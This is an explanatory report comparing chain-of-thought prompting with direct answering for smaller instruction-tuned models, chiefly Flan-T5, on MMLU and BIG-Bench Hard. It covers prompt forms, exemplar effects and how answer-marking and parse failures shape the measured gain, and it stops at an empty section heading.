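# Chain-of-thought prompting versus direct answering on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU for smaller instruction-tuned models

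## The benchmarks, the models and the two ways of answering

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. It can answer a question directly, giving only the answer, often a single letter, or it can first write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought (CoT). Researchers compare the two methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Much of this work uses MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and language problems on which earlier models did worse than people.

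Flan-T5, a family of fairly small models from Google, was less accurate with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting than with direct answering, although written reasoning often makes a model more accurate. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest Flan-T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 52.6 percent on MMLU with direct answers and 47.9 percent with CoT. On BIG-Bench Hard, it scored 45.6 percent with direct answers and 41.6 percent with CoT. The model and the questions were the same in both runs. The loss could come from the wording of the prompt, the program that marks the replies, or a poor fit between the tasks and what a model of this size and training can write.

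### The models

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. T5, the model Flan-T5 is based on, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. To write a reply, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text (typically the most probable one) and repeats the computation with that token included. A chain of thought can affect the answer because the model computes the answer from the text before it, including the written steps. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

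Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, introduced T5 as an encoder-decoder model. The encoder network reads the whole input, and the decoder network then writes the output token by token, using the encoder's result and what it has already written. PaLM, a larger Google model, is decoder-only, meaning that a single network treats the prompt and the reply as one continuous sequence. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *UL2*, point out that an encoder-decoder model generally has about twice the parameters of a decoder-only model that needs the same computation, since it keeps separate parameters for input and output. Comparing parameter counts therefore makes T5 look larger next to PaLM than its computation warrants. By the figures of Zhou and colleagues, the T5 with 11 billion parameters needs nearly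 the same computation per token as the PaLM with 8 billion (13.9 billion arithmetic operations against 12.6 billion).

Models of both kinds start with pretraining, a long first phase of training on raw text without human labels. For T5, Raffel and colleagues took about 750 gigabytes of cleaned English web text, deleted 15 percent of the tokens at random, put a marker in each gap and trained the model to write the missing pieces. Decoder-only models such as PaLM learn to predict the next token instead. Raffel and colleagues then framed every further task for T5 as producing output text from input text. In classification tasks the target output was a single word, such as "entailment" when the first of two sentences implies the second, so the model was in effect practising direct answering.

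Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) applied it to a model with 137 billion parameters, using more than 60 datasets rewritten as plain-language instructions. They tested the resulting model, FLAN, on kinds of task absent from the training. Google's next collection, the Flan mixture of 2022, had about 1,800 tasks, nine of which came with rationales (written explanations leading to an answer). Flan-T5 is T5 after training on this mixture. According to *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), the mixture contains prompts with and without solved examples, and some that call for reasoning, so Flan-T5 had at least some practice with written steps before anyone tested it on them. The same researchers kept MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard out of the training data,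 and removed MMLU tasks from one of the source collections to make sure. Scores on the two benchmarks therefore measure how well the tuning carries over to tasks outside it.

Flan-T5 comes in five sizes: 80 million, 250 million, 780 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM tuned on the same Flan mixture, comes in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Flan-UL2 has 20 billion parameters. Tay and colleagues pretrained its base model, UL2, on several gap-filling tasks at once, some with short gaps and some with very long ones. They then tuned it on the Flan mixture with nearly the same settings as the earlier Flan models. The cutoff for a small model is a matter of convention, and in *The CoT Collection*, Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) call any model below 100 billion parameters small. That includes all of these models except the largest Flan-PaLM.

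### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark to measure how much models learn during pretraining about the subjects that people study. It has 15,908 questions across 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, computer science, law and professional medicine. Some fields appear at more than one level, so high school psychology and professional psychology count as two subjects. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam.

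Every MMLU question has four options, so random guessing would give an average accuracy of 25 percent. Non-specialists whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5 percent, and the researchers estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8 percent, partly by educated guess. Many questions require recalling a fact, while those in subjects such as college mathematics often require several steps of working.

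For each subject, the researchers set aside five questions as exemplars, the solved examples that come before the test question in a prompt. Zhou and colleagues use all five, as is usual. The test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in each subject. In the original procedure, the prompt starts with a line naming the subject and ends with the word "Answer:". The tester then takes whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice, so the model does not have to write anything. MMLU therefore began as a test of direct answering, and using chain-of-thought prompting on it requires a different procedure.

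### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) consists of 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a larger benchmark of 204 tasks. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models had already beaten the average human rater on 65 percent of the BIG-Bench tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists the criteria for excluding tasks from BBH. A task was excluded if the best reported model beat the average human rater, if it had more than three subtasks or fewer than 103 examples, if it lacked scores from human raters, or if it was not graded by multiple choice or exact match with the reference answer.

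That last criterion affects any comparison of the two ways of answering. BBH collects tasks on which the strong models of the time, including GPT-3 and PaLM, scored below the human raters when they answered directly, so another method has plenty of room to do better. A drop in score from written reasoning is therefore more surprising on BBH than on MMLU, whose makers did not pick its subjects by looking at models' scores.

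Papers differ in how many tasks they count in BIG-Bench Hard. Logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects each come in versions with three, five and seven objects. Papers that treat each of the two as one task count 23, while Kim and colleagues count the versions separately and get 27. Counting them separately changes the average slightly, because the two kinds of puzzle then make up six of 27 tasks instead of two of 23.

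Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, divide the tasks into 12 language tasks and 11 algorithmic ones. A short procedure could solve an algorithmic task once someone had extracted the data from the question. This group consists of:

- Boolean expressions, multi-step arithmetic, object counting and word sorting, whose names describe them;
- Dyck languages (closing a series of open brackets in the right order) and geometric shapes (naming a shape from the code that draws it);
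- logical deduction (ordering objects from clues), temporal sequences (working out when an event could have happened) and web of lies (who tells the truth, given what each person says about another);
- navigate (whether a list of moves leads back to the start) and tracking shuffled objects (who holds what after a series of swaps).

The language tasks depend more on the meaning of words or on knowledge of the world:

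- causal judgment, date understanding, movie recommendation and sports understanding (whether a sentence about sport is plausible);
- disambiguation QA (what a pronoun refers to), hyperbaton (the normal order of adjectives) and salient translation error detection;
- snarks (which of two sentences is sarcastic) and ruin names (which edit of a film title or musician's name is funny);
- formal fallacies, penguins in a table and reasoning about colored objects.

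The division between the groups is loose. The language tasks include telling valid arguments from fallacies, which requires logic, and answering questions about a table of penguins, which can involve looking up values and counting. Most tasks have 250 test questions, though snarks has 178 and causal judgment has 187. Each task comes with three exemplars that include written reasoning.

The chance level on BBH is high and varies by task. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues observe in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) that eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and another five have at most five. They also found shortcuts. In the geometric shapes task, for example, the answer is always a triangle when the drawing code has three line commands. The questions are short, about 700 characters on average, and most need only a few steps of reasoning. By 2025 leading models scored above 90 percent,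 and reports on new models no longer included BBH. Flan-T5 scores in the forties at best, so its scores still have room to rise or fall.

### One question in four forms

A tester can ask for a direct answer or a chain of thought, either without exemplars (zero-shot) or with a few (few-shot). The table shows the four combinations for a small puzzle in the style of tracking shuffled objects, with a correct reply in the last column. To save space, the few-shot prompts contain one exemplar, but a real BBH prompt would have three.

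| Form | Prompt | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot direct | Ana has a cup, Ben a hat and Cy a pen. Ana and Ben swap. Then Ben and Cy swap. What does Cy have? (A) cup (B) hat (C) pen. Give only the letter. | (A) |
| Few-shot direct | Dee has a key, Eli a map and Fay a coin. Dee and Fay swap. Then Dee and Eli swap. What does Eli have? (A) key (B) map (C) coin. Answer: (C). Ana has a cup, Ben a hat and Cy a pen. Ana and Ben swap. Then Ben and Cy swap. What does Cy have? (A) cup (B) hat (C) pen. Answer: | (A) |
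| Zero-shot CoT | Ana has a cup, Ben a hat and Cy a pen. Ana and Ben swap. Then Ben and Cy swap. What does Cy have? (A) cup (B) hat (C) pen. Let's think step by step. | After the first swap Ben has the cup. After the second, Cy has the cup. The answer is (A). |
| Few-shot CoT | Dee has a key, Eli a map and Fay a coin. Dee and Fay swap. Then Dee and Eli swap. What does Eli have? (A) key (B) map (C) coin. Answer: After the first swap Dee has the coin. After the second, Eli has the coin. The answer is (C). Ana has a cup, Ben a hat and Cy a pen. Ana and Ben swap. Then Ben and Cy swap. What does Cy have? (A) cup (B) hat (C) pen. Answer: | After the first swap Ben has the cup. After the second, Cy has the cup. The answer is (A). |

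The two few-shot prompts differ only in the exemplar's answer, which is just a letter in the direct version and two sentences of working followed by the letter in the CoT version. Nothing else in the prompt asks for reasoning. A model that answers directly has to work out the effect of both swaps before it writes its first token. A model that writes the steps can work through one swap at a time, but it may write a wrong step and build on it.

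*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the few-shot CoT form by combining two older ideas. Earlier researchers had trained models to produce rationales for arithmetic problems, which worked but required many good rationales, and these are expensive to write. Others had shown that a large model can pick up a task from a few exemplars in its prompt, without training, although this worked poorly on problems that need reasoning. Wei and colleagues put the rationales into the exemplars, so that each one consisted of a question, a chain of thought and an answer. They wrote a single set of eight by hand for most of their arithmetic tests. They avoided the word "explanation" because explanations in earlier work typically came after the answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before it. Later that year, Kojima and colleagues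 found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could replace the exemplars in large models, and Kim and colleagues credit them with this zero-shot form.

### The CoT gain

The quantity at issue is the difference between two accuracies:

**CoT gain = accuracy with chain of thought − accuracy with direct answers**

The difference is the chain-of-thought score minus the direct score, in percentage points, so it is negative when chain-of-thought prompting does worse. For the largest Flan-T5, the figures from Zhou and colleagues give 47.9 − 52.6 = −4.7 points on MMLU and 41.6 − 45.6 = −4.0 points on BBH. Some papers instead report relative changes, which are easy to confuse with points. The 4.0-point fall on BBH is a relative fall of about 9 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU, so direct answering put the model 27.6 points above chance, and chain-of-thought prompting reduced that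 margin by about a sixth.

Each benchmark score is an average over tasks. Zhou and colleagues give every task the same weight, however many questions it has, so the gain on a benchmark equals the mean of the gains on its tasks. A mean gain of about −4 points on BBH could come from all 23 tasks losing about four points each, or from 11 tasks gaining 10 points each while the other 12 lose 17 each.

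## Zero-shot and few-shot prompts: how written steps are elicited

The CoT gain, which is the chain-of-thought score minus the direct-answer score, measures the effect of written reasoning only if the model writes out its reasoning in the chain-of-thought run and not in the direct run. A tester can request reasoning with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" (zero-shot) or include a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot). Flan-T5 often wrote no reasoning when given only the phrase, and its average score on BIG-Bench Hard was lower with either kind of prompt than with direct answering.

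### What each prompt supplies

"Let's think step by step" fits any question, which is its main advantage. It does not specify how many steps the model should write, what a step looks like or where the answer goes. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the original procedure of Kojima and colleagues as having two stages, one to obtain the reasoning and one to obtain the answer. Khan and colleagues instead use a single prompt and have a program search the reply for the answer.

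Few-shot exemplars show the model how to set out its reasoning and answer. A language model tends to continue the pattern of the text it is given, so after several exemplars with chains of thought, the most likely continuation of the test question is another chain of about the same length, ending with the answer introduced by the same words.

Exemplars also convey information unrelated to reasoning. In its review of earlier research, *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists the set of possible answers, the kind of input to expect and the layout of the prompt. The few-shot direct prompt conveys all of this too, so exemplars can raise both the CoT score and the direct score used to calculate the CoT gain.

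According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the zero-shot phrase improves performance on many benchmarks, though often by less than a prompt written for the particular task. This holds for models that respond to the phrase by writing steps.

### Flan-T5 and the zero-shot phrase

Kim and colleagues found that smaller models, including Flan-T5, often wrote no rationale even when the prompt contained "Let's think step by step". Flan-T5's encoder-decoder architecture may contribute to this. In a decoder-only model, the phrase can serve as the start of the reply, which the model then continues. In Flan-T5, the phrase is normally part of the input, and the decoder starts a new output, which in training was usually a short answer.

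To get a chain of thought from every model, Kim and colleagues required each rationale to be at least 8 tokens long. For tasks with fixed options, they then added "[ANSWER]" after the rationale and took the option the model gave the highest probability. For tasks that require a written answer, they took whatever the model wrote after that marker. In the direct runs, they ranked the options without a rationale or compared the model's whole reply with the correct answer.

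Eight tokens can hold very little reasoning. In the puzzle about Ana, Ben and Cy, the eight-word sentence "After the first swap Ben has the cup" already meets the minimum but covers only one of the two swaps. The rule also concerns only length, so a model can satisfy it by repeating part of the question or by writing an answer in a full sentence. Since the program ranks the options after any rationale, however poor, such a reply still receives a mark and counts towards the CoT score.

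A CoT score from this procedure is therefore the accuracy after at least eight tokens of text, whether or not that text contains reasoning. If most rationales contained no reasoning, a fall in accuracy might come from the unfamiliar words between the question and the answer rather than from faulty steps. One way to check would be to replace each rationale with meaningless text of the same length and rank the options again.

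The two runs also differ in their use of randomness. Kim and colleagues generated the rationales with nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the most probable ones (here, those that together make up 80 percent of the probability). Ranking the options directly involves no random choice, so an unlucky token could cause an error only in the CoT run.

The table gives their zero-shot averages over the 27 BIG-Bench Hard datasets. T0 and Tk-Instruct are versions of T5 that other groups tuned on their own collections of instructions. GPT-3 is a much larger OpenAI model without instruction tuning.

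| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion | 27.45 | 26.64 | −0.81 |
| Tk-Instruct, 3 billion | 29.90 | 29.86 | −0.04 |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 37.14 | 34.06 | −3.08 |
| T0, 11 billion | 33.57 | 31.83 | −1.74 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 30.71 | 33.60 | +2.89 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 40.99 | 38.57 | −2.42 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 33.60 | 38.30 | +4.70 |

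Flan-T5 lost accuracy with CoT at both sizes, and the 3-billion model had the largest loss in the table. Its CoT score was still higher than that of the other 3-billion models, and the 11-billion Flan-T5 with CoT roughly matched GPT-3. A negative CoT gain can thus mean that a model is unusually good at answering directly, not necessarily that it is bad at the tasks when it writes first. The larger Tk-Instruct gained accuracy with CoT, so the forced rationale does not lower the score of every model based on T5.

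CoT lowered the 11-billion Flan-T5's average score on tasks with fixed options but appears to have raised it on tasks where the model writes out the answer. On the 23 datasets with fixed options, Kim and colleagues report 47.05 percent for direct answers and 43.32 percent for CoT, a loss of 3.7 points. The other four datasets are Dyck languages, multi-step arithmetic, object counting and word sorting. Together with the overall averages, these figures imply that the model scored about 6 percent on those four with direct answers and about 11 percent with CoT. Even a short rationale may have helped there, although the added answer marker could also have made correct answers easier to recognise.

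The losses are somewhat larger with few-shot prompts. Zhou and colleagues' scores with three exemplars show a loss of 4.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and 4.0 points for the 11-billion-parameter model. Tay and colleagues' figures for the larger model show a loss of 3.9 points.

The extra point or so can't be attributed to the exemplars, because the two studies differ in other ways. Zhou and colleagues tuned their own copies of Flan-T5, averaged over 23 tasks rather than Kim and colleagues' 27 datasets, and required an exact match to the correct answer. Under exact matching, a chain of thought that never reaches a recognisable answer counts as wrong, whereas Kim and colleagues' ranking always produces an answer on tasks with fixed options.

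Flan-T5 lost accuracy with both the zero-shot phrase and three worked exemplars, which is more informative than the difference in size between the two losses. If the phrase had lowered accuracy only because it didn't show what a chain of thought looks like, the exemplars should have removed the loss.

### Other wordings of the request

The loss might still be specific to one prompt phrase. Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, compared a direct prompt with nine zero-shot reasoning prompts on six models, including Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters). They used 198 multiple-choice questions, 33 from each of six datasets: CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA (general knowledge), WorldTree and OpenBookQA (science), and MedQA and MedMCQA (medical exams). None of the questions came from MMLU or BIG-Bench Hard.

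The questions had between two and five options, which makes accuracy hard to average, so Hebenstreit et al. used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the model's answers and the correct ones. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from chance, so guessing scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. On MedQA, Flan-T5-XXL had an alpha of 0.02, close to the score for guessing, although its average accuracy was 22 percent.

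| Prompt | Flan-T5-XXL (alpha) | GPT-4 (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only (direct) | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Longer step-by-step phrase after the question | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| The same longer phrase before the question | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Describe a plan, then answer | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Spell out every detail of the reasoning | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Rephrase the question, then reason | 0.46 | 0.78 |
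| Add useful facts and answer sub-questions | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Write a dialogue between professor and student | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Answer, criticise the answer, answer again | 0.41 | 0.76 |

Compared with direct prompting, all nine reasoning prompts raised GPT-4's score, while eight of them lowered Flan-T5-XXL's and the ninth raised it by only 0.01. These differences are small for a test of this size. Flan-T5-XXL's 95 percent confidence interval was 0.41 to 0.58 with the direct prompt and 0.38 to 0.55 with "Let's think step by step". The study therefore cannot establish that this phrase lowers the model's score, but it also gives no sign that a better wording would have raised it.

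Flan-T5 also had an advantage in this test, because its instruction tuning included CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. Hebenstreit et al. suspect that this raised its overall score. It may also have affected the comparison of prompts, because Kim and colleagues list StrategyQA and a set of explanations for CommonsenseQA among the nine sources of rationales in the Flan mixture. A third of the test questions therefore came from datasets on which Flan-T5 had been trained to write rationales.

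For later models, the wording of the request makes little difference. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, tried several common reasoning phrases as the opening of replies from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and found very little variation in average accuracy. Khan and colleagues compared prompts with and without "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For models such as GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B, the phrase raised or lowered the score by about two points at most.

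Sprague and colleagues point out that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write a chain of thought (CoT) by default when they receive a reasoning problem. A prompt that doesn't ask for steps would then still produce reasoning, and the tester would be comparing two CoT runs. With Flan-T5, the risk is that both runs contain almost no reasoning. The prompt is therefore poor evidence of what the model wrote, and a tester has to read the replies.

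### What exemplars add

As part of a larger test of 14 models on 20 datasets, Sprague and colleagues also compared the CoT gain with and without exemplars. Adding exemplars did little to change which datasets benefited from CoT. The gains were also similar in size, with some differences on datasets that involve logic or other formal rules. Only one dataset, a task about assigning people to teams, began to benefit from CoT when exemplars were added. The researchers attribute this to the task's last step, which is complicated to describe in an instruction and clearer in an example.

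This result applies only partly to Flan-T5. The smallest models tested had 7 billion parameters, and none was an encoder-decoder model. Sprague and colleagues included MMLU in their few-shot tests, with five exemplars per question, but ran BIG-Bench Hard only zero-shot.

If exemplars rarely change where CoT helps, they may be doing something other than teaching a model to reason. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using GSM8K and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Their models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and every prompt, with or without exemplars, told the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Exemplars seemed to help under the usual GSM8K marking program, which took the last number in the reply as the answer. But without exemplars, the models often wrote another number after the box.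 When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the boxed number, the zero-shot prompt did better than the few-shot ones.

The researchers then removed the content of the exemplars in stages, still using the old marking program. They first replaced the question in each exemplar with "xxx", then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing words "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage. The closing words alone still helped somewhat, but without them accuracy returned to the zero-shot level. The exemplars mainly showed these models the format that the marking program expected.

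With the corrected marking, exemplars clearly raised the accuracy of three weaker models, Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and first Qwen 7B. They did not help the newer Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is far smaller than the two older models, so size alone does not determine whether a model needs exemplars. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models have seen so much step-by-step reasoning in training that they no longer need to see it in the prompt. By that account, exemplars should help Flan-T5, an older model with few rationales in its tuning data. Its CoT score on BIG-Bench Hard is higher in the few-shot tests than in the zero-shot test, but the gap is larger for its direct score.

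A model can also have the same average accuracy under two prompts but get different questions right. Llama 3.1 8B was almost equally accurate on GSM8K without exemplars and with eight of them. It missed 91 questions in both settings, another 92 only without exemplars, and another 91 only with them. About half of its errors in each setting were on questions it got right in the other.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) deleted text from exemplars for as long as the model's output stayed correct. The task was to turn descriptions of small programs into logical formulas. On average, they could remove 65 percent of the characters. The models mostly needed the labels and formulas, and much of the ordinary prose could be removed. About 86 percent of the text could be removed for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with about 52 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, so the smaller model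 relied on more of the exemplar. This was a formatting task with a strict layout, and a reasoning benchmark might give a different figure.

### Exemplars with invalid reasoning

Making the reasoning in an exemplar wrong tests more directly what a model takes from it. Schaeffer and colleagues did this on BIG-Bench Hard with Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on program code. They compared answer-only exemplars with two sets of CoT exemplars, one valid and one invalid. For the invalid set, they rewrote the reasoning in each task's three exemplars to include nonsensical steps but still end in the correct answer. One exemplar for Boolean expressions reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the ground that English does not allow multiple negatives. In another, for date understanding, the reasoning is that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018.

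Averaged over all tasks, accuracy was highest with valid CoT exemplars, slightly lower with invalid ones, and lowest with answer-only exemplars. Results varied widely between tasks, and no kind of prompt was best on all tasks. While preparing the prompts, the researchers found that the standard exemplars for at least three tasks already contained mistakes. In the one for multi-step arithmetic, −41 changes to −61 without explanation, and the product of −61 and −3 is given as 123 instead of 183. The final answer of 123 is correct because −41 × −3 = 123. Earlier researchers had obtained large gains with these flawed exemplars.

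The result shows that exemplars with invalid logic can provide most of the benefit of valid ones. The invalid exemplars were still about the right subject, broke the answer into steps, had a similar length and ended with the correct answer in the usual place. From these, Codex could pick up the pattern of writing several steps about the problem before answering, and its training could supply the content of the steps. Because the experiment tested the reasoning in the prompt, it does not show whether Codex's own steps were valid or whether its answers depended on them.

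The result also comes from only one capable model. A model that cannot work out the steps on its own has less to rely on when the exemplars are wrong, and the gains Cheng and colleagues found in weak models suggest that such models do use the exemplars' content. Exemplars can show Flan-T5 the form of a chain of thought, but this is of little use if the model then writes wrong steps.

Correct exemplars can also lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues changed the questions in exemplars but kept every answer correct. In maths problems they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles when the question asked how many there were. In logic problems they added distracting facts and shuffled the premises, leaving the reasoning and the answer unchanged. These changes could substantially lower accuracy on ordinary test questions, especially for smaller models and harder tasks. In a separate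 test on film-review sentiment, some models did worse with altered exemplars than with none. A small model's few-shot score on a BIG-Bench Hard task may therefore depend on how closely the task's three exemplars resemble the test questions, as well as on whether they contain reasoning.

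## Marking the answers and building the direct baseline

The benchmark score depends only on the final answer that a marking program finds in the model's reply. CoT replies are longer and more varied than direct ones, so the marking can lower a CoT score even when the reasoning is sound. The direct score has a different weakness, because many recent models write out their reasoning even when asked for only the answer.

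### From reply to score

A marking program usually searches for an agreed phrase, such as "The answer is", extracts what follows, and compares it with the reference answer. Under exact match, the two must be identical apart from details such as spaces or capital letters. The marking program of *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, searches for "Final Answer:" followed by true, false or a whole number. It ignores the reasoning before that phrase and gives no partial credit.

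A parse failure is a reply from which the program can't extract an answer. In the puzzle about Ana, Ben and Cy, a model that ends with "so Cy has the cup" has solved the problem, but a program that searches for a letter won't find one. A chain of thought can also repeat itself, stop after one step or reach the length limit. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of how language models make environmental decisions, tight length limits left about 95 percent of the replies from two reasoning models without a readable choice. Letting the models finish and extracting the choice in a separate step made at least 96 percent of the replies usable.

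Testers treat parse failures in at least three ways. *PetriBench* counts them as wrong, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves them out of the score, and *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, replaces each with a random answer. The choice hardly matters when nearly every reply can be parsed, as in the chatbot study, where the program extracted an answer from 99.9 percent of replies.

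The scoring of unreadable replies matters more for a model that often breaks the format. Suppose a model scores 57 percent with direct answers, all of them readable. With CoT, 90 percent of its replies are readable, and 60 percent of those are correct. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong gives a CoT score of 54 percent, 3 points below the direct score. Leaving them out gives 60 percent, 3 points above it. If the questions have four options, replacing the unreadable replies with random guesses gives 56.5 percent on average, half a point below it.

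Marking programs can fail to read a very high share of small models' replies. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 instruction-tuned models without exemplars. The models were allowed to reason but told to finish with "Final answer:" and the letter of their chosen option. For some of these models, the table gives the share of MMLU replies that the marking program could not read.

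| Model | Parameters | Parse failures on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM | 135 million | 97.6 |
| SmolLM | 360 million | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 | 600 million | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 9.0 |
| EuroLLM | 1.7 billion | 94.1 |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 21.8 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 2.6 |
| EuroLLM | 9 billion | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.9 |

Larger models were mostly better at keeping to a format, but the Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters almost never failed, so a small model can learn to do it.

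A program can also find the answer and still mark it incorrectly, for example by rejecting "Final answer: B) Paris" because it does not exactly match "B". Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the program's marks with those of a large language model, which agreed with human markers on 97.5 percent of a sample. The program put Llama 3 8B's MMLU accuracy 26.4 points too low. Parse failures caused half a point of this error, and faulty comparison caused the rest.

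Marking problems can be reason enough to give up written reasoning. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), an open contest on linguistics puzzles, 33 teams tried CoT. It lowered scores on average, partly because it made answers harder to extract and used up time. None of the top six teams kept it. When the organisers tested leading models outside the contest, a better extraction program raised one Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

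### Ranking the options

On multiple-choice questions, a tester can avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the options. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One is the original MMLU procedure of comparing the probabilities of the option letters. The other is to show only the question, without the options, and compute the probability of each option's full text. A long text would lose this comparison merely because it has more tokens, each of which lowers the total probability, so the tester averages the logarithm of the probability over the tokens:

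**score of an option = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n**

Here n is the number of tokens in the option, and each p is the probability of one token given the question and the option's earlier tokens. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

A model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent on MMLU when the tester ranks the options, because ranking always produces an answer. It can score close to zero when it has to write its answer, because a program may be unable to read what it writes. If the tester ranks the options in the direct run but extracts written answers in the CoT run, parse failures can lower only the CoT score.

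Ranking can also underestimate a model. Chat models often start a reply with words other than the answer, so the most probable of the four letters at the first position may not match the answer the model then writes. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B scored 30.2 percent on MMLU by first-token probability and 50.8 percent by its written answers. For a Mistral model of the same size, the two scores were 53.2 and 53.6 percent.

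Mixing the two methods can make a small CoT gain look large. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured average MMLU accuracy across their models at 39.9 percent by ranking the options, 59.4 percent when the models had to write only the answer, and 62.0 percent when the models could reason first. The CoT gain is therefore 22.1 points over the ranked score but 2.6 points over the written direct answers.

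The Flan-T5 studies each used one marking method for both runs. Kim and colleagues ranked the options, and Zhou and colleagues report exact match as their measure.

### Flan-T5-Small on MMLU

Parse failures could matter a lot, as the smallest Flan-T5, with 80 million parameters, shows. Zhou and colleagues report that it scored 28.7 percent on MMLU with direct answers and 12.1 percent with CoT, although guessing would give 25 percent. Bad reasoning alone should not push the score so far below chance, because the model would still pick the right letter about a quarter of the time. Many of its CoT replies probably contained no answer that the program could read.

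If parse failures count as wrong, the score is a product of two numbers:

**score = share of replies that are readable × accuracy when readable**

If the readable CoT answers were no better than guesses, with an accuracy of 25 percent, then the CoT score of 12.1 percent implies that about 48 percent of the replies were readable (12.1 / 25). If the model was as accurate on them as it was with direct answers, which scored 28.7 percent, the share was about 42 percent (12.1 / 28.7). These shares are inferences from the published scores, since Zhou and colleagues do not report a parse-failure rate. On the guessing assumption, marking only the readable replies would have reduced the loss from CoT from 16.6 points to 3.7.

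The same formula is less informative for the 11-billion-parameter model, whose CoT scores are well above chance. Its CoT score is 91 percent of its direct score on both MMLU (47.9 vs. 52.6) and BIG-Bench Hard (41.6 vs. 45.6). If the model was as accurate on readable CoT replies as with direct answers, parse failures in about 9 percent of CoT replies would explain the whole loss on either benchmark. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a similar parse-failure rate on MMLU.

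However, a model of the same size also lost 3.7 points in Kim and colleagues' zero-shot test, which used tasks with fixed options and ranked those options, so there were no parse failures. Unreadable answers therefore probably don't fully explain the larger model's loss.

### Reasoning in the direct replies

Sprague and colleagues noted that some recent systems write a chain of thought by default. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, found that many recent models do this, and that asking them for a chain of thought changed little. Among models without a built-in reasoning mode, chain-of-thought prompting raised average accuracy slightly, mainly in those that did not already work step by step. It also made answers more variable, and models sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right.

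Switching off a model's reasoning mode does not reliably prevent this. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with the mode off or at its lowest setting. On questions from MMLU and a harder version of it, 45.57 percent of the replies still contained a visible step of reasoning. When they told the models to answer directly without reasoning, the share fell to 5.39 percent. The share also varied by subject. With the mode off, Qwen3 32B reasoned in 59.7 percent of its replies on science and mathematics subjects but 10.7 percent on social sciences.

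### Requested and forced baselines

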